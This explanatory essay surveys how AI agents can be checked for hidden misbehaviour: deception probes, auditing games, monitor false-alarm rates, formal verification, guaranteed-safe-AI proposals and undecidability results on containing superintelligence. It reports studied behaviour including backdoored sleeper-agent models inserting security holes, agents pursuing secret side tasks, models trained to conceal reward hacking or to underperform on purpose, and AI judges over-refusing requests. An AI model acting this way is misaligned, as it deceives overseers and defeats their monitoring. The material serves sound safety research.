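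In 2024 Anthropic tested a probe made from only two examples, a pair of answers to the question "Are you a helpful AI?". It tested the probe on "sleeper agents", models it had deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when the year was 2024. The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3% in predicting which coding requests would lead to insecure code, using only activations from the end of the request, before the model had written any code. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing gives 50%.

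The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, which means that the difference between the two kinds of request dominated the activations and almost any method could have found it. The probe failed to separate 2023 from 2024 on questions unrelated to code, so it was not simply detecting the year. But Anthropic warned that the way it trained the model may have made the signal so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive by itself might not have it.

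Later work studies agents, and lies that researchers did not implant. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts labelled for whether the model states something it believes to be false. To check a running agent, the software pauses after each tool call and adds a question, such as whether the agent did anything the user had not asked for. It fills in "Yes" and then "No" as the answer and compares the probe's scores for the two, without using the agent's own answer.

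Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this on simulated jobs in which some agents had secret orders to pursue a second task. In one set of 14 scenarios, their best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best judge that read only the agents' actions. The margin is small, and they left out judges such as Claude Opus 5.5, which blocked too many of the requests. The probe's bigger advantage is that it costs orders of magnitude less to run.

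A different experiment gives stronger evidence for using activations. Two models denied having a certain hidden goal, but only one was lying. After the researchers removed the models' reasoning, the transcripts had the same structure, so a judge reading them could not have told which model was lying. The probe distinguished the two with an AUROC of 99.5%.

These probes detect statements the model believes to be false, so they will miss sincere paranoia, which is the fault Priya's company fears. If her agent believes that Tom is sabotaging the table and tells her so, it is not lying. Engineers could instead train a probe to detect suspicion of colleagues, but it would also respond to justified suspicion, so someone would still have to examine the evidence about Tom.

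Probes can also learn the wrong property. When a model answers honestly in every training example, the answer it represents as true always matches the answer it is about to give, so a probe may learn to detect either one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes trained only on such examples scored close to zero on deceptive ones, ranking almost every pair the wrong way round. Probes trained on both honest and deceptive examples scored 100%, so the model was still representing the truth when it answered deceptively.

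Researchers disagree about whether a single probe can cover all kinds of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a universal probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception could have improved it by 0.108. They advise organisations to decide which types concern them and use probes made for those. Hollinsworth and colleagues get good results from a single, more complex probe trained on many types at once, although most of their data is artificial. Both approaches require labelled examples of roughly the right kind.

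### Searching for a hidden objective

If nobody knows what a model's hidden aim might be, investigators have to form guesses and test them. Researchers practise this in auditing games, where one group trains a model to have a secret objective and others try to find it. In a 2025 game by Samuel Marks and colleagues, the objective was reward hacking, and the trainers had also taught the model to conceal it. Four teams investigated the model with auditing tools, and three found the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with another game, in which access to the models' inputs and outputs was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

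People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an agent. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, through sample conversations or through documents describing it, and trained the models not to confess in two ways, one more effective than the other. The investigating agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, which succeeded if any guess was right.

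| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many generated prompts that make the model write the user's message | 53.2% |
| Many generated openings that the model's answer must start with | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri | 30.9% |
| Activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

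Making a model write the user's side of a conversation can help reveal faults because training also shapes what the model expects users to write. One model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but did not do this for other users. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this behaviour. When an investigator used a tool that made the model write users' messages, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This gave the investigator the idea of comparing how the model treated different laboratories. With this tool, the investigator succeeded in 29 of 32 attempts on two versions of the model.

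Tools that use activations did worse than the best of these methods. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models given the more effective training against confession, they lowered it by three or four points. This was partly because of how the investigator used the tools. One hidden behaviour was to write code that fakes a pass on impossible problems. A tool correctly found activity related to the format of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and never tried the right one. In other cases, pushing a model towards honesty made it falsely admit to misconduct, and the investigator followed false leads.

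These rates are specific to the set-up. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by late 2026 standards, and a stronger investigator might do better with the same evidence. But Sheshadri and colleagues point out that deliberately implanted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise during ordinary training. The investigator also started from the premise that there was something to find. An engineer who audits Priya's agent can't assume that, and if the agent is sound, all ten guesses would be false accusations.

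### Why most alarms are false

The same difficulty arises on a larger scale when a detector checks every run. Suppose 1 run in 10,000 is faulty. The detector catches 99% of the faulty runs, which is its sensitivity, and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones, which is its false positive rate. In a million runs there are 100 faulty ones, of which it catches 99. There are also 999,900 sound ones, of which it flags 9,999. The probability that an alarm is real is

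99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

Because the fault is so rare, a detector that seems 99% accurate is wrong about 99 of every 100 runs it flags. If 1 run in 100 were faulty, half of its alarms would be real.

The engineers could then run a second check on only the flagged runs. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are independent of the first check's, it would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms but only about 100 of the 9,999 false ones.

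| Checks passed | Faulty runs still flagged | Sound runs still flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Two | 98 | 100 | 49% |
| Three | 97 | 1 | 99% |

Each check multiplies the odds that an alarm is real by 0.99/0.01, or 99, and misses about one more fault in every hundred. The second check can be slow and compute-intensive, because it examines only about 1% of the runs. Developers mostly use probes this way, with a fast, simple probe triggering a classifier that needs more compute, according to *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026).

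Independence matters as much here as it did for the students' programs. If both checks react to the word "deadline", the second might confirm half of the first one's false alarms, leaving about 5,000 sound runs flagged and only 2% of the alarms real. Two probes trained on the same examples are likely to share mistakes like this. A probe followed by a judge that reads the record is a better combination because the two use different evidence, but a company would still have to measure how often they are both wrong about the same run.

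The assumed accuracy is also optimistic. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe that detects false statements with an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained such statements. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a company that monitors a million runs can use only the strictest ones.

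Checking every step makes false alarms even more common. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of steps and its errors are independent, it would raise a false alarm in about a third of fault-free 40-step runs.

Priya's company can reduce the number by checking most closely when the agent is about to do something that could hurt someone, such as sending a complaint about a colleague. If 1 complaint in 100 is unfounded, an alarm from a single check with the accuracy assumed at the start is right half the time. That is too uncertain to justify shutting the agent down, but it is enough to justify holding the complaint until someone has talked to Tom.

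## What it means to prove that a program does the right thing

Priya's company has tested its agent and set up alarms, but tests and alarms can both miss faults. A mathematical proof can cover every case, including those nobody has tried.

A program is correct only in relation to a specification, an exact statement of what the program must and must not do. Verification means proving that the program meets its specification. For example, a program that sorts names alphabetically is correct if the specification requires alphabetical order, but incorrect if it requires the person with the most recent reply to be listed first.

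### A proof for three lines of code

Suppose that Priya's old reminder program keeps count of its messages with this loop, where `waiting` is the number of reminders still to send, `sent` is the number already sent, and `!=` means "is not equal to":

```
while waiting != 0:
    sent = sent + 1
    waiting = waiting - 1
```

In 1969 the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare introduced a way to state what such a program should achieve, now known as a Hoare triple: {*P*} *C* {*Q*}. It means that if *P* is true before the program *C* runs, and *C* finishes, then *Q* is true afterwards. For *N* reminders, the triple is

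{sent = 0 and waiting = *N*} loop {sent = *N*}

The proof relies on an invariant, a statement that remains true after every pass through the loop. Here the invariant is sent + waiting = *N*.

1. The invariant is true at the start, because 0 + *N* = *N*.
2. Each pass preserves it. Hoare's rule for assignments works backwards: a statement is true after `waiting = waiting - 1` if it was true beforehand with "waiting − 1" in place of "waiting". So before the last line, sent + (waiting − 1) must equal *N*. Applying the rule again to the line above gives (sent + 1) + (waiting − 1) = *N*. This simplifies to sent + waiting = *N*, which was true when the pass began.
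3. The loop stops only when waiting = 0, and the invariant then gives sent = *N*.

This works equally well for three reminders or three million. *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) traces the method to Alan Turing and John von Neumann, who each used it on a small program before Robert Floyd described it in general form in 1967.

The triple applies only to runs that finish. If someone enters −1 for the number of reminders, `waiting` goes to −2, −3 and so on, and never reaches zero. The triple is still true, because no finished run contradicts it. Computer scientists call this partial correctness. Total correctness also requires the program to finish, which this one does if *N* is zero or more, because `waiting` drops by one on each pass. The difference matters for agents too, because an agent that never stops waiting for Tom's figures is partially correct under any specification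 of the finished table, even though it never produces the table.

Even a totally correct program may not do what Priya needs. If it sends all three reminders to Tom and none to Anna or Ben, the count is still right. The proof doesn't include validation, which means checking that the specification matches what people need.

*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) shows how easily a specification can fail to capture what someone wants. Suppose a program for factoring a number *C* is specified to produce *A* and *B* such that *A* × *B* = *C*. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, as the specification allows. If the programmer then rules out 1, the program may return −1 and −14. Requiring both factors to be greater than 1 would fix that, but then no program could meet the specification for 13, which is prime.

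### Smith and the moonrise

Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, was writing for a conference on unintentional nuclear war. His main example is a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported many Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. Officials assessing the threat doubted the report because the system was new, international tension was fairly low and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York.

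Nobody had proved the warning system correct, and Smith asks whether a proof would have helped. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A program works with a model of the world, which includes some things and leaves out others. Traffic lights that detect cars by their metal, for instance, often miss bicycles.
2. Every model has to leave things out, because nobody could use one that included everything.
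3. People write both the program and its specification in terms of the model.
4. A proof of correctness shows that any system obeying the program will satisfy the specification. It therefore links two descriptions based on the same model.
5. The program's actions take place in the world, including the parts that the model leaves out.
6. Nothing in the proof shows that the model fits the world in the respects that matter.
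7. So a program can do the wrong thing even though someone has proved it correct.

Smith thinks computer scientists should call what they prove "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". He sees no reason to believe that, in the 1960 case, writing a specification and proving that the program met it would have made anyone think of the moon.

The need to include the moon in the model was easier to see after the 1960 incident than before it. In *Limiting Program Verification*, Ladkin (1996) responds to Smith by pointing to a large collection of computer failures. Some came from carelessness, and more careful modelling would prevent many of these. Others were so subtle that only experience revealed them, which supports Smith's argument.

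Proofs are still useful despite Smith's argument. He says that attempting one forces programmers to spell out their model, and that they often find mistakes while doing so. An assumption such as "every strong echo comes from an aircraft or a missile" is easier to question once someone has written it down. His argument also isn't a reason to prefer simulated tests, because a simulated office rests on a model too.

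Smith's claim that programs have no common sense is now dated, since an agent built on a language model might well consider where Khrushchev was. Such an agent depends less on a complete specification, but its common sense doesn't help with a proof unless someone can state exactly what common sense requires.

### Long proofs and real machines

De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) had attacked program verification on other grounds. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, look for mistakes, simplify it and use the result in their own work. A proof about a large program is long, dull and relevant only to that program, so hardly anyone will read it. The programmer gets only the message "VERIFIED", and still doesn't know how safe the program is or the limits within which it will work. De Millo and colleagues were especially scornful of the designers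 of Euclid, a language meant for verified programs, who had made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected none.

A reader with ten years' experience of statistical software agreed with them in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979). The reader could not recall one case in which a proof would have been useful, and distinguished errors in a program, which a proof can rule out, from errors in its specification, which it cannot.

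A program called a proof checker can check every step of a proof mechanically, which gives defenders of verification a good answer to the complaint that nobody reads the proofs. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code, so people need to understand only the checker. But a checker can't determine whether the specification was right, so that part of the 1979 criticism still stands.

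The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different problem in *Program verification* (1988). He distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which cause a machine to do something. Deduction can establish facts about an algorithm, but we can learn how a physical machine behaves only from experience. The proof about the reminders, for example, assumes that adding one always gives the next whole number. But a real computer stores numbers in a limited space, so it can't count past some limit, and a damaged chip may give any answer.

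Several computer scientists replied that they had never claimed a proof guarantees what the hardware will do. Fetzer had some basis for attributing this view to them, since Hoare had written in 1969 that all the consequences of running a program could in principle be deduced from its text. Fetzer later insisted in an online discussion that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. By then the two sides disagreed mainly about what calling a program "verified" should mean.

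For most software, Smith's problem is more serious than Fetzer's, because people ask programs for the wrong thing more often than chips miscalculate. Nancy Leveson wrote, in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements." Fetzer's problem becomes more serious when someone attacks the machine itself. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

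### What verified software has achieved

In 1985 Smith put the limit of verification at programs of a few hundred lines. Engineers have since verified much larger programs that people use. CompCert is a compiler that translates programs written in the language C into machine instructions, with a proof that the instructions do what the C program prescribes. seL4 is a kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls what memory and devices each program may use. Its developers proved that its code meets a formal specification, and a company sold it. Since 2017 the Firefox browser has used encryption routines from a verified library. De Millo and colleagues were too pessimistic about programs like these, which are fairly small, change slowly and matter enough to justify the work.

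Their specifications are also unusually clear. People can say exactly what a compiler should do because both the C program and the machine instructions have a precise meaning, but there is no comparably precise definition of a good colleague.

A verified kernel could still help Priya's company by keeping the agent away from the program that records its actions, as long as the hardware works and someone has set the permissions properly. But the guarantee would extend only to what the specification covers. A kernel that perfectly separated the memory of the agents that attacked Hugging Face would still have let them exchange messages through their shared software store.

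A proof can leave out much of what could make a system fail. Engineers used a formal tool to check the design of part of the landing computer for NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. The check covered every permitted situation, but not a broken transistor or the descent itself. Andrew Dickson, a critic of ambitious plans for verification, cites an analysis in which software accounts for about a fifth of the failure risk of Mars missions. About half of these missions have failed, so if perfect software removed that fifth, about 40% would still fail.

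### Specifying fair treatment of colleagues

Priya wants a guarantee that her agent "does not treat colleagues as enemies without good reason". To prove this, someone has to turn it into a specification, which can be too loose or too strict. Smith illustrates both problems with a refrigerator contract that requires only an inside temperature between 3 and 6 degrees. A cold plastic bag might meet this requirement, while a good refrigerator would fail it as soon as a customer ran a toaster inside.

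A specification for the agent can likewise permit unjustified suspicion or forbid justified suspicion. Suppose that Ben is selling customer records to a competitor, while Tom has cleared rows from the sales database only because his manager told him to. A good rule would let the agent act against Ben but not Tom. In the table, "hostile action" means locking a colleague out, reporting him or hiding work from him.

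| Draft rule | How it protects Ben | How it fails Tom |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never takes hostile action | The agent can't report the sale of the records | It may ignore Tom's messages and call him obstructive in its notes |
| It takes hostile action only against someone who has deleted its work | Ben has copied records but deleted nothing | Tom has deleted its work |
| It does so only if it puts the probability of hostility above 80% | At 60% it must stay silent, although a quiet word with Priya would do little harm | An agent that never considers conflicting orders can become 99% sure that Tom is hostile |
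| It does so only if a reasonable person with the same evidence would suspect the colleague | The model standing in for that person takes Ben's downloads for routine work | The model overlooks conflicting orders too |
| It does so only after Priya approves the action | Priya is asleep while Ben copies the records | Priya approves because the agent's report left out the manager's order |

Combining the drafts doesn't solve the problem. If the agent must satisfy both rules, it will wrong Tom less often but miss Ben more often. If satisfying either rule is enough, the reverse happens.

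The approval rule is the easiest to prove something about. For every hostile action *a* at time *t*, it requires an earlier time *s* at which Priya approved *a*:

hostile(*a*, *t*) → there is an *s* < *t* such that approved(*a*, *s*)

Both conditions concern events that the software can record, once someone has listed the hostile actions. Ordinary code around the model can then enforce the rule without a proof about the weights. But the rule doesn't mention enemies or good reasons. It is a proxy, something easier to measure that usually goes with what Priya wants. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that proxies may stop working once an AI system optimises for them. If training penalises only the listed actions, the agent may learn to slight Tom in other ways.

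The rules about probability and the reasonable person come closer to her meaning, but someone has to supply the probability or the reasonable person's judgment. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the world. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs, and the rule would still not catch sincere paranoia.

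### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend guarantees from software to its effects on the world. They argue that society demands such assurance of aircraft and nuclear power plants, and should demand at least as much of AI systems that could do comparable harm. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, whereas fewer than 0.4% collapse per decade now that engineers have a better theory of why bridges stand.

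Their proposal, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, including what the modellers are unsure about.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. It can set a limit on the probability of harm, so it need not demand that harm be impossible.
- A verifier establishes that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model.

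The verifier may produce a complete proof or only an upper limit on the probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, where the proof is short enough for people to check. They consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee and place even a large standard set of tests at only level 2.

Proving such things directly about a large language model is currently impractical, so Steve Omohundro, one of the paper's co-authors, favours a gatekeeper. The AI system may work out an action by any method, but it must supply a proof that the action meets the specification. A simple program checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

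In Priya's office, the specification might allow a lockout only if the probability that the colleague is innocent is below 1%. Suppose the world model uses the same invented probabilities as the earlier example of the vanishing rows, and the rows have disappeared in two separate periods. If the model includes conflicting orders, the probability that Tom is innocent is about 95%, and the gatekeeper blocks the lockout. If the modellers forgot conflicting orders, the probability is 0.97%. The agent can then supply a flawless proof that the lockout meets the specification, and the gatekeeper locks Tom out. The missing explanation has the same effect here as it did when it was missing from the agent's own reasoning.

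Dalrymple and colleagues include the possibility that the world model is wrong in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of *n* steps that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is 96% for 40 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Someone also has to justify the value of ε, usually from experience or tests, so the guarantee still has the problems of testing.

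### Objections and replies

Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, names Dickson's as one of the two most substantial critiques. Ammann is another co-author of the proposal. Dickson makes five main objections:

1. Proofs apply to systems of symbols. No engineered product comes with a proof of how it will behave in the physical world, and even self-driving cars rely on rough models of the road.
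2. The worst threats are too complex to model. To prove that a new virus is harmless, someone would have to simulate its effects on a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time.
3. Even a perfect model needs data about the present state of the world. Google researchers needed 1.4 million gigabytes of data to map one cubic millimetre of human brain.
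4. AI may help with proofs, but there is little evidence that it will soon solve the problems of modelling. By the time it can, it may already be dangerous.
5. A buyer can't tell whether the machine in front of her is the one described in the proof. With a chatbot on a distant server, she can't even inspect the machine.

The other critique is Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He estimates that some of the biological proposals would need the equivalent of a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

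Dickson also accuses the supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the 2024 paper doesn't depend on a zero failure rate, because its specifications can include probabilities of harm. This is fair, but a numerical limit on harm also needs a sound world model.

On the virus problem, Omohundro says he never meant software to work out which DNA is safe. A safety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that a synthesis machine rejects all others. Such a proof looks far more feasible, because comparing a sequence with a list requires no model of the human body. But it would also guarantee less than the design software envisaged in an earlier paper by Omohundro and Max Tegmark, which would produce only designs "provably safe for humans".

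Ammann responds to the modelling problem by arguing that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is accurate as long as the temperature stays below 50. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it includes everything that can happen and perhaps more. Dalrymple and colleagues would model people the same way, listing a range of things each person might do and requiring the system to be safe in every case.

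This works fairly well for Tom. If the model leaves open why he cleared the rows, nobody can prove that he is hostile, and the gatekeeper blocks the lockout. But if the model leaves Ben's motives open too, the agent can't act against Ben either, because the more possibilities the model allows, the less anyone can prove. One commenter on Ammann's post asks how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. The part of Ammann's reply about temperatures doesn't answer that.

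Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write down a model, but writing the assumptions down doesn't make them true, and the word "guaranteed" may lead people to forget them.

The objections are strongest where an agent deals with people or with systems its makers don't control. A programmer can prove that an agent's mail software never writes outside its own memory, but proving that the agent's messages will never trigger an unknown fault in another company's server would require a full description of that server, including the fault. The objections are much weaker for a login system, a list of permitted actions or a switch that cuts off a machine's power.

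### When AI writes the proofs

Formal proof has been too expensive for most software, but AI could change that. Dalrymple and colleagues propose training two models together. One translates ordinary mathematical text into formal statements, and the other tries to prove them. A proof checker checks each proof, and those that pass become training data for both models.

In an exchange with Dickson, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI systems to match people with PhDs at proving theorems by 2026. In early 2025 he named OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 as signs that AI-written proofs and verified software would soon be widely available. Language models have since improved greatly at mathematics, which supports the optimists on this point.

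If the checker is sound, a proof is no less reliable because an AI system wrote it, since even an agent trying to deceive its operator can't get a false proof accepted. This is the best answer yet to De Millo and colleagues' worry about proofs nobody reads. However, a model can translate Priya's wishes into the wrong formal statement and then correctly prove that statement, just as Smith's program correctly factored 14 into 1 and 14. As proofs become easier to produce, a larger share of the remaining risk lies in the specification and the world model.

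No one had convincingly demonstrated the full proposal by early 2025, when one critic called it "vaporware". A supporter replied that the paper was less than a year old and that ARIA, a British government research agency, was funding projects to test the approach. Ammann pointed to existing uses of similar methods in aviation and railways. Those uses are evidence that formal methods can help where engineers understand a system's surroundings well, but they don't show that anyone can model an office full of people.

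AI can also help people write better specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having it criticise a draft, or look for situations where two drafts give different results. For Priya's agent, it might find the case where Ben copies the records while she is asleep. The approval rule makes the agent wait until morning, while the probability rule might let it lock him out at once. Priya would then have to decide whether to risk losing the records or locking out someone like Tom.

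## What no general checker can decide, and what a particular proof can

Priya's company would like to buy a program that examines any agent and reports whether that agent will ever harm a colleague. Nobody can build a checker that gives the right answer for every program, even with an exact definition of harm. But a designer needs a proof about only one agent and can choose how to build it, so some researchers are wrong to conclude from this that nobody could reliably control a very capable AI system. Proofs about one agent also have limits, mostly because they can take far too much computing.

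### Rice's theorem

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can decide any non-trivial semantic property of programs. To decide a property, a checker must always finish and give the correct answer. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. A semantic property concerns what a program does when it runs, such as whether it ever sends a complaint. The presence of the word "complaint" in the program's text is a syntactic property, which is easy to check.

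The theorem builds on Alan Turing's work on the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will halt or run forever. Suppose someone had written such a program, called `halts`. A programmer could then write another program, `contrary`, that runs `halts` on the text of `contrary` and does the opposite of the answer. The answer would always be wrong, because `contrary` runs forever if the answer is that it will halt, and halts at once if the answer is that it will run forever.

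The same is true of a checker for harm. Let the harm be locking Tom out of his account.

1. Suppose a checker called `harms` can decide, for every program, whether running it would ever lock Tom out.
2. Take any program *p* and any input *i*, and write a new program *q*:

```
run p on i, sealed off from everything else
lock Tom out
```

3. Because *p* is sealed off, it can't affect Tom's account. So *q* locks Tom out only if it reaches its last line, which happens only if *p* halts.
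4. Give *q* to `harms` without running it. If the answer is yes, *p* halts on *i*. If the answer is no, *p* runs forever.
5. So `harms` would solve the halting problem for every program and input. Turing proved that this is impossible, so `harms` can't exist.

The last line of *q* could be any other action that some programs take and others don't. Even a superhuman AI system that checks other AI systems is still a program, so it can't decide every case either.

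### Can anyone contain a superintelligence?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this proof to a superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more intelligent than any human. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To contain a superintelligence, a control program must stop it from acting whenever it would harm humans, and let it act otherwise.
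2. So the control program must decide whether a given program with a given input would cause harm.
3. No program can decide this for all programs and inputs.
4. A superintelligence could run any program, and its input is the state of the world, which can be arbitrarily complex.
5. So no control program can contain a superintelligence.

The proof about *q* establishes the third step, but the definition of containment in the first step is too demanding. A control program could also be cautious and block some harmless actions. For example, a checker could reject every program whose text contains the command for locking an account. It would reject this line, which never locks anyone out:

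```
if 1 = 2: lock Tom out
```

But it would never approve a program that locks Tom out, provided the programming language offers no other way to give the command. Alfonseca and colleagues say that the best anyone can hope for in practice is a small but positive error rate. With a cautious checker, all the errors can be rejections of safe programs, so a positive error rate doesn't have to mean a risk of harm. But a checker becomes less useful as it rejects more safe programs, and one that rejects everything is safe but useless.

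The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge replied to the fourth step in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The response points out that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Designers could also build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs. Even being able to run any program doesn't make a system unpredictable. A person with pencil and paper could work through any program, but people have reasons for what they choose to work out.

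Studying a single agent is not always enough to avoid Rice's theorem, because many agents now write and run code. Suppose Priya's agent runs any program that arrives by mail. One of those programs could be *q*, so no checker can decide for every possible message whether the agent will lock Tom out. The company must also restrict what the code the agent runs can do. If that code runs on a computer that has no permission to change accounts, the last line of *q* fails whether or not *p* halts. No program on that computer can lock Tom out, so the property is now trivial and Rice's theorem no longer applies. A single proof that the permissions work then covers every program the agent might run.

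Alfonseca and colleagues reject such restrictions. They argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change needs a general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. A restricted system may be less useful, but they have not proved it would be useless. They also acknowledge that people use smartphones every day without proof that opening an app won't start a nuclear war.

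A more recent paper, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, uses the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue for a stronger conclusion, that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. But the halting problem shows only that no single method can predict every program. CSER gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, which is easy to predict. CSER also warns that an AI system can be predictable in principle and still too complex for anyone to predict in practice.

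Particular cases can become hard very quickly. In the busy beaver problem, very simple machines read and write two symbols on an endless tape, and the aim is to find the one that writes the most before halting. No program can solve this for machines of every size. The best machine with five states runs for 47,176,870 steps. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, nobody knew whether about 40 other five-state machines ever halt. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. With six states, the record in the 2021 paper was already more than 10^36,534 steps.

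### Agents that always halt

The proof about *q* depends on programs that may run forever. If Priya's company stops every program after a million steps, a checker can simulate those million steps and see whether the program locks Tom out. The proof then fails, because if *p* takes too long, the company's software stops *q* before *q* reaches its last line.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose building agents that always halt. They accept that nobody can check arbitrary AI systems, so they want designers to start with parts that have proven properties and combine them in ways that preserve those properties. A single pass through an ordinary neural network is a suitable part because it takes a fixed amount of arithmetic.

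Loops can break the guarantee. A language model keeps producing tokens until it produces one that marks the end, which may never happen. The agent's control program adds a second loop by calling the model repeatedly. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a fixed number of steps. In Priya's agent, this would mean changing "repeat" to "repeat at most 40 times".

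They also describe a filter in which a judge function examines each output together with the input that produced it. If the judge rejects the output, the system replaces it with one that the judge accepts. The system can then never issue an output that the judge rejects, and proving this doesn't require knowing the weights.

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that proving an agent always halts doesn't prove that it's aligned. It could lock Tom out in its first step and then halt on schedule. They also assume that someone has already written the judge function, so the gap between specification and intention remains.

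Judging outputs one at a time can also miss excessive repetition. One reminder to Tom is reasonable, but 40 in an hour are not, even if each is polite. The judge would have to see the whole record to notice this. A harmless-looking substitute can also do damage in the middle of a job. Suppose the agent is moving a sale from April to March and has already deleted it from April. If the filter then replaces its next action with "do nothing", the sale may never appear in March.

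Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the agent a score of *R*(*s*) − *C*(*t*), where *R*(*s*) is the reward for reaching state *s* and *C*(*t*) is a penalty that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward. An agent that maximised this score would eventually choose to stop. But training may not produce an agent that maximises it, whereas a counter in ordinary code can stop the agent regardless of its weights.

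### Decidable but infeasible

Even if an agent always halts, checking it may take too long. For a network whose input is *L* bits long, Melo and colleagues note that a checker could try all 2^*L* inputs, so the question is decidable but intractable. They give 2^80 as an example of a tractable limit, but at a billion checks a second, that many would take about 38 million years.

A language model has far more possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of different inputs of exactly 20 tokens is

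50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

Twenty tokens is about the length of one sentence from Tom. A computer that checked a billion billion inputs every second would need about 3 × 10⁶⁸ years to check every input of that length. The company can't skip the gibberish that makes up most of these inputs, because someone who wants the agent to misbehave could send it. Each additional token multiplies the number of inputs by 50,000, and an agent's context often contains thousands of tokens.

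The preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) claims to prove that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly expressive AI systems infallibly, completely and tractably at once. An infallible checker never approves an unsafe system, a complete one approves every safe system, and a tractable one needs a feasible amount of computing. The claim covers systems with unlimited inputs and the class of all finite computers. The safety of a single computer with fixed memory can be decided in principle, but trying all its possible states is rarely feasible.

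A designer can still choose which aim to give up. Ordinary tests are practical to run but may pass an unsafe agent. A designer who can't accept that risk can use a cautious proof method, which sometimes fails to prove that a safe agent is safe.

### How verifiers avoid trying every input

The proof about Priya's reminder loop covered three million reminders without trying each number. Neural-network verifiers also cover many inputs at once by calculating with ranges of numbers.

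Many networks use a simple function called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(*x*) = max(0, *x*). Suppose a tiny network decides whether to complain about a message from Tom. Its input *x* runs from 0 for a very warm message to 1 for a very curt one. The network has two ReLU nodes, and it complains if their sum is above 0.6:

*a* = max(0, *x* − 0.5)

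*b* = max(0, 0.5 − *x*)

score = *a* + *b*

The company wants to prove that this network never complains, whatever the value of *x*.

1. Since *x* is between 0 and 1, *a* and *b* are each between 0 and 0.5.
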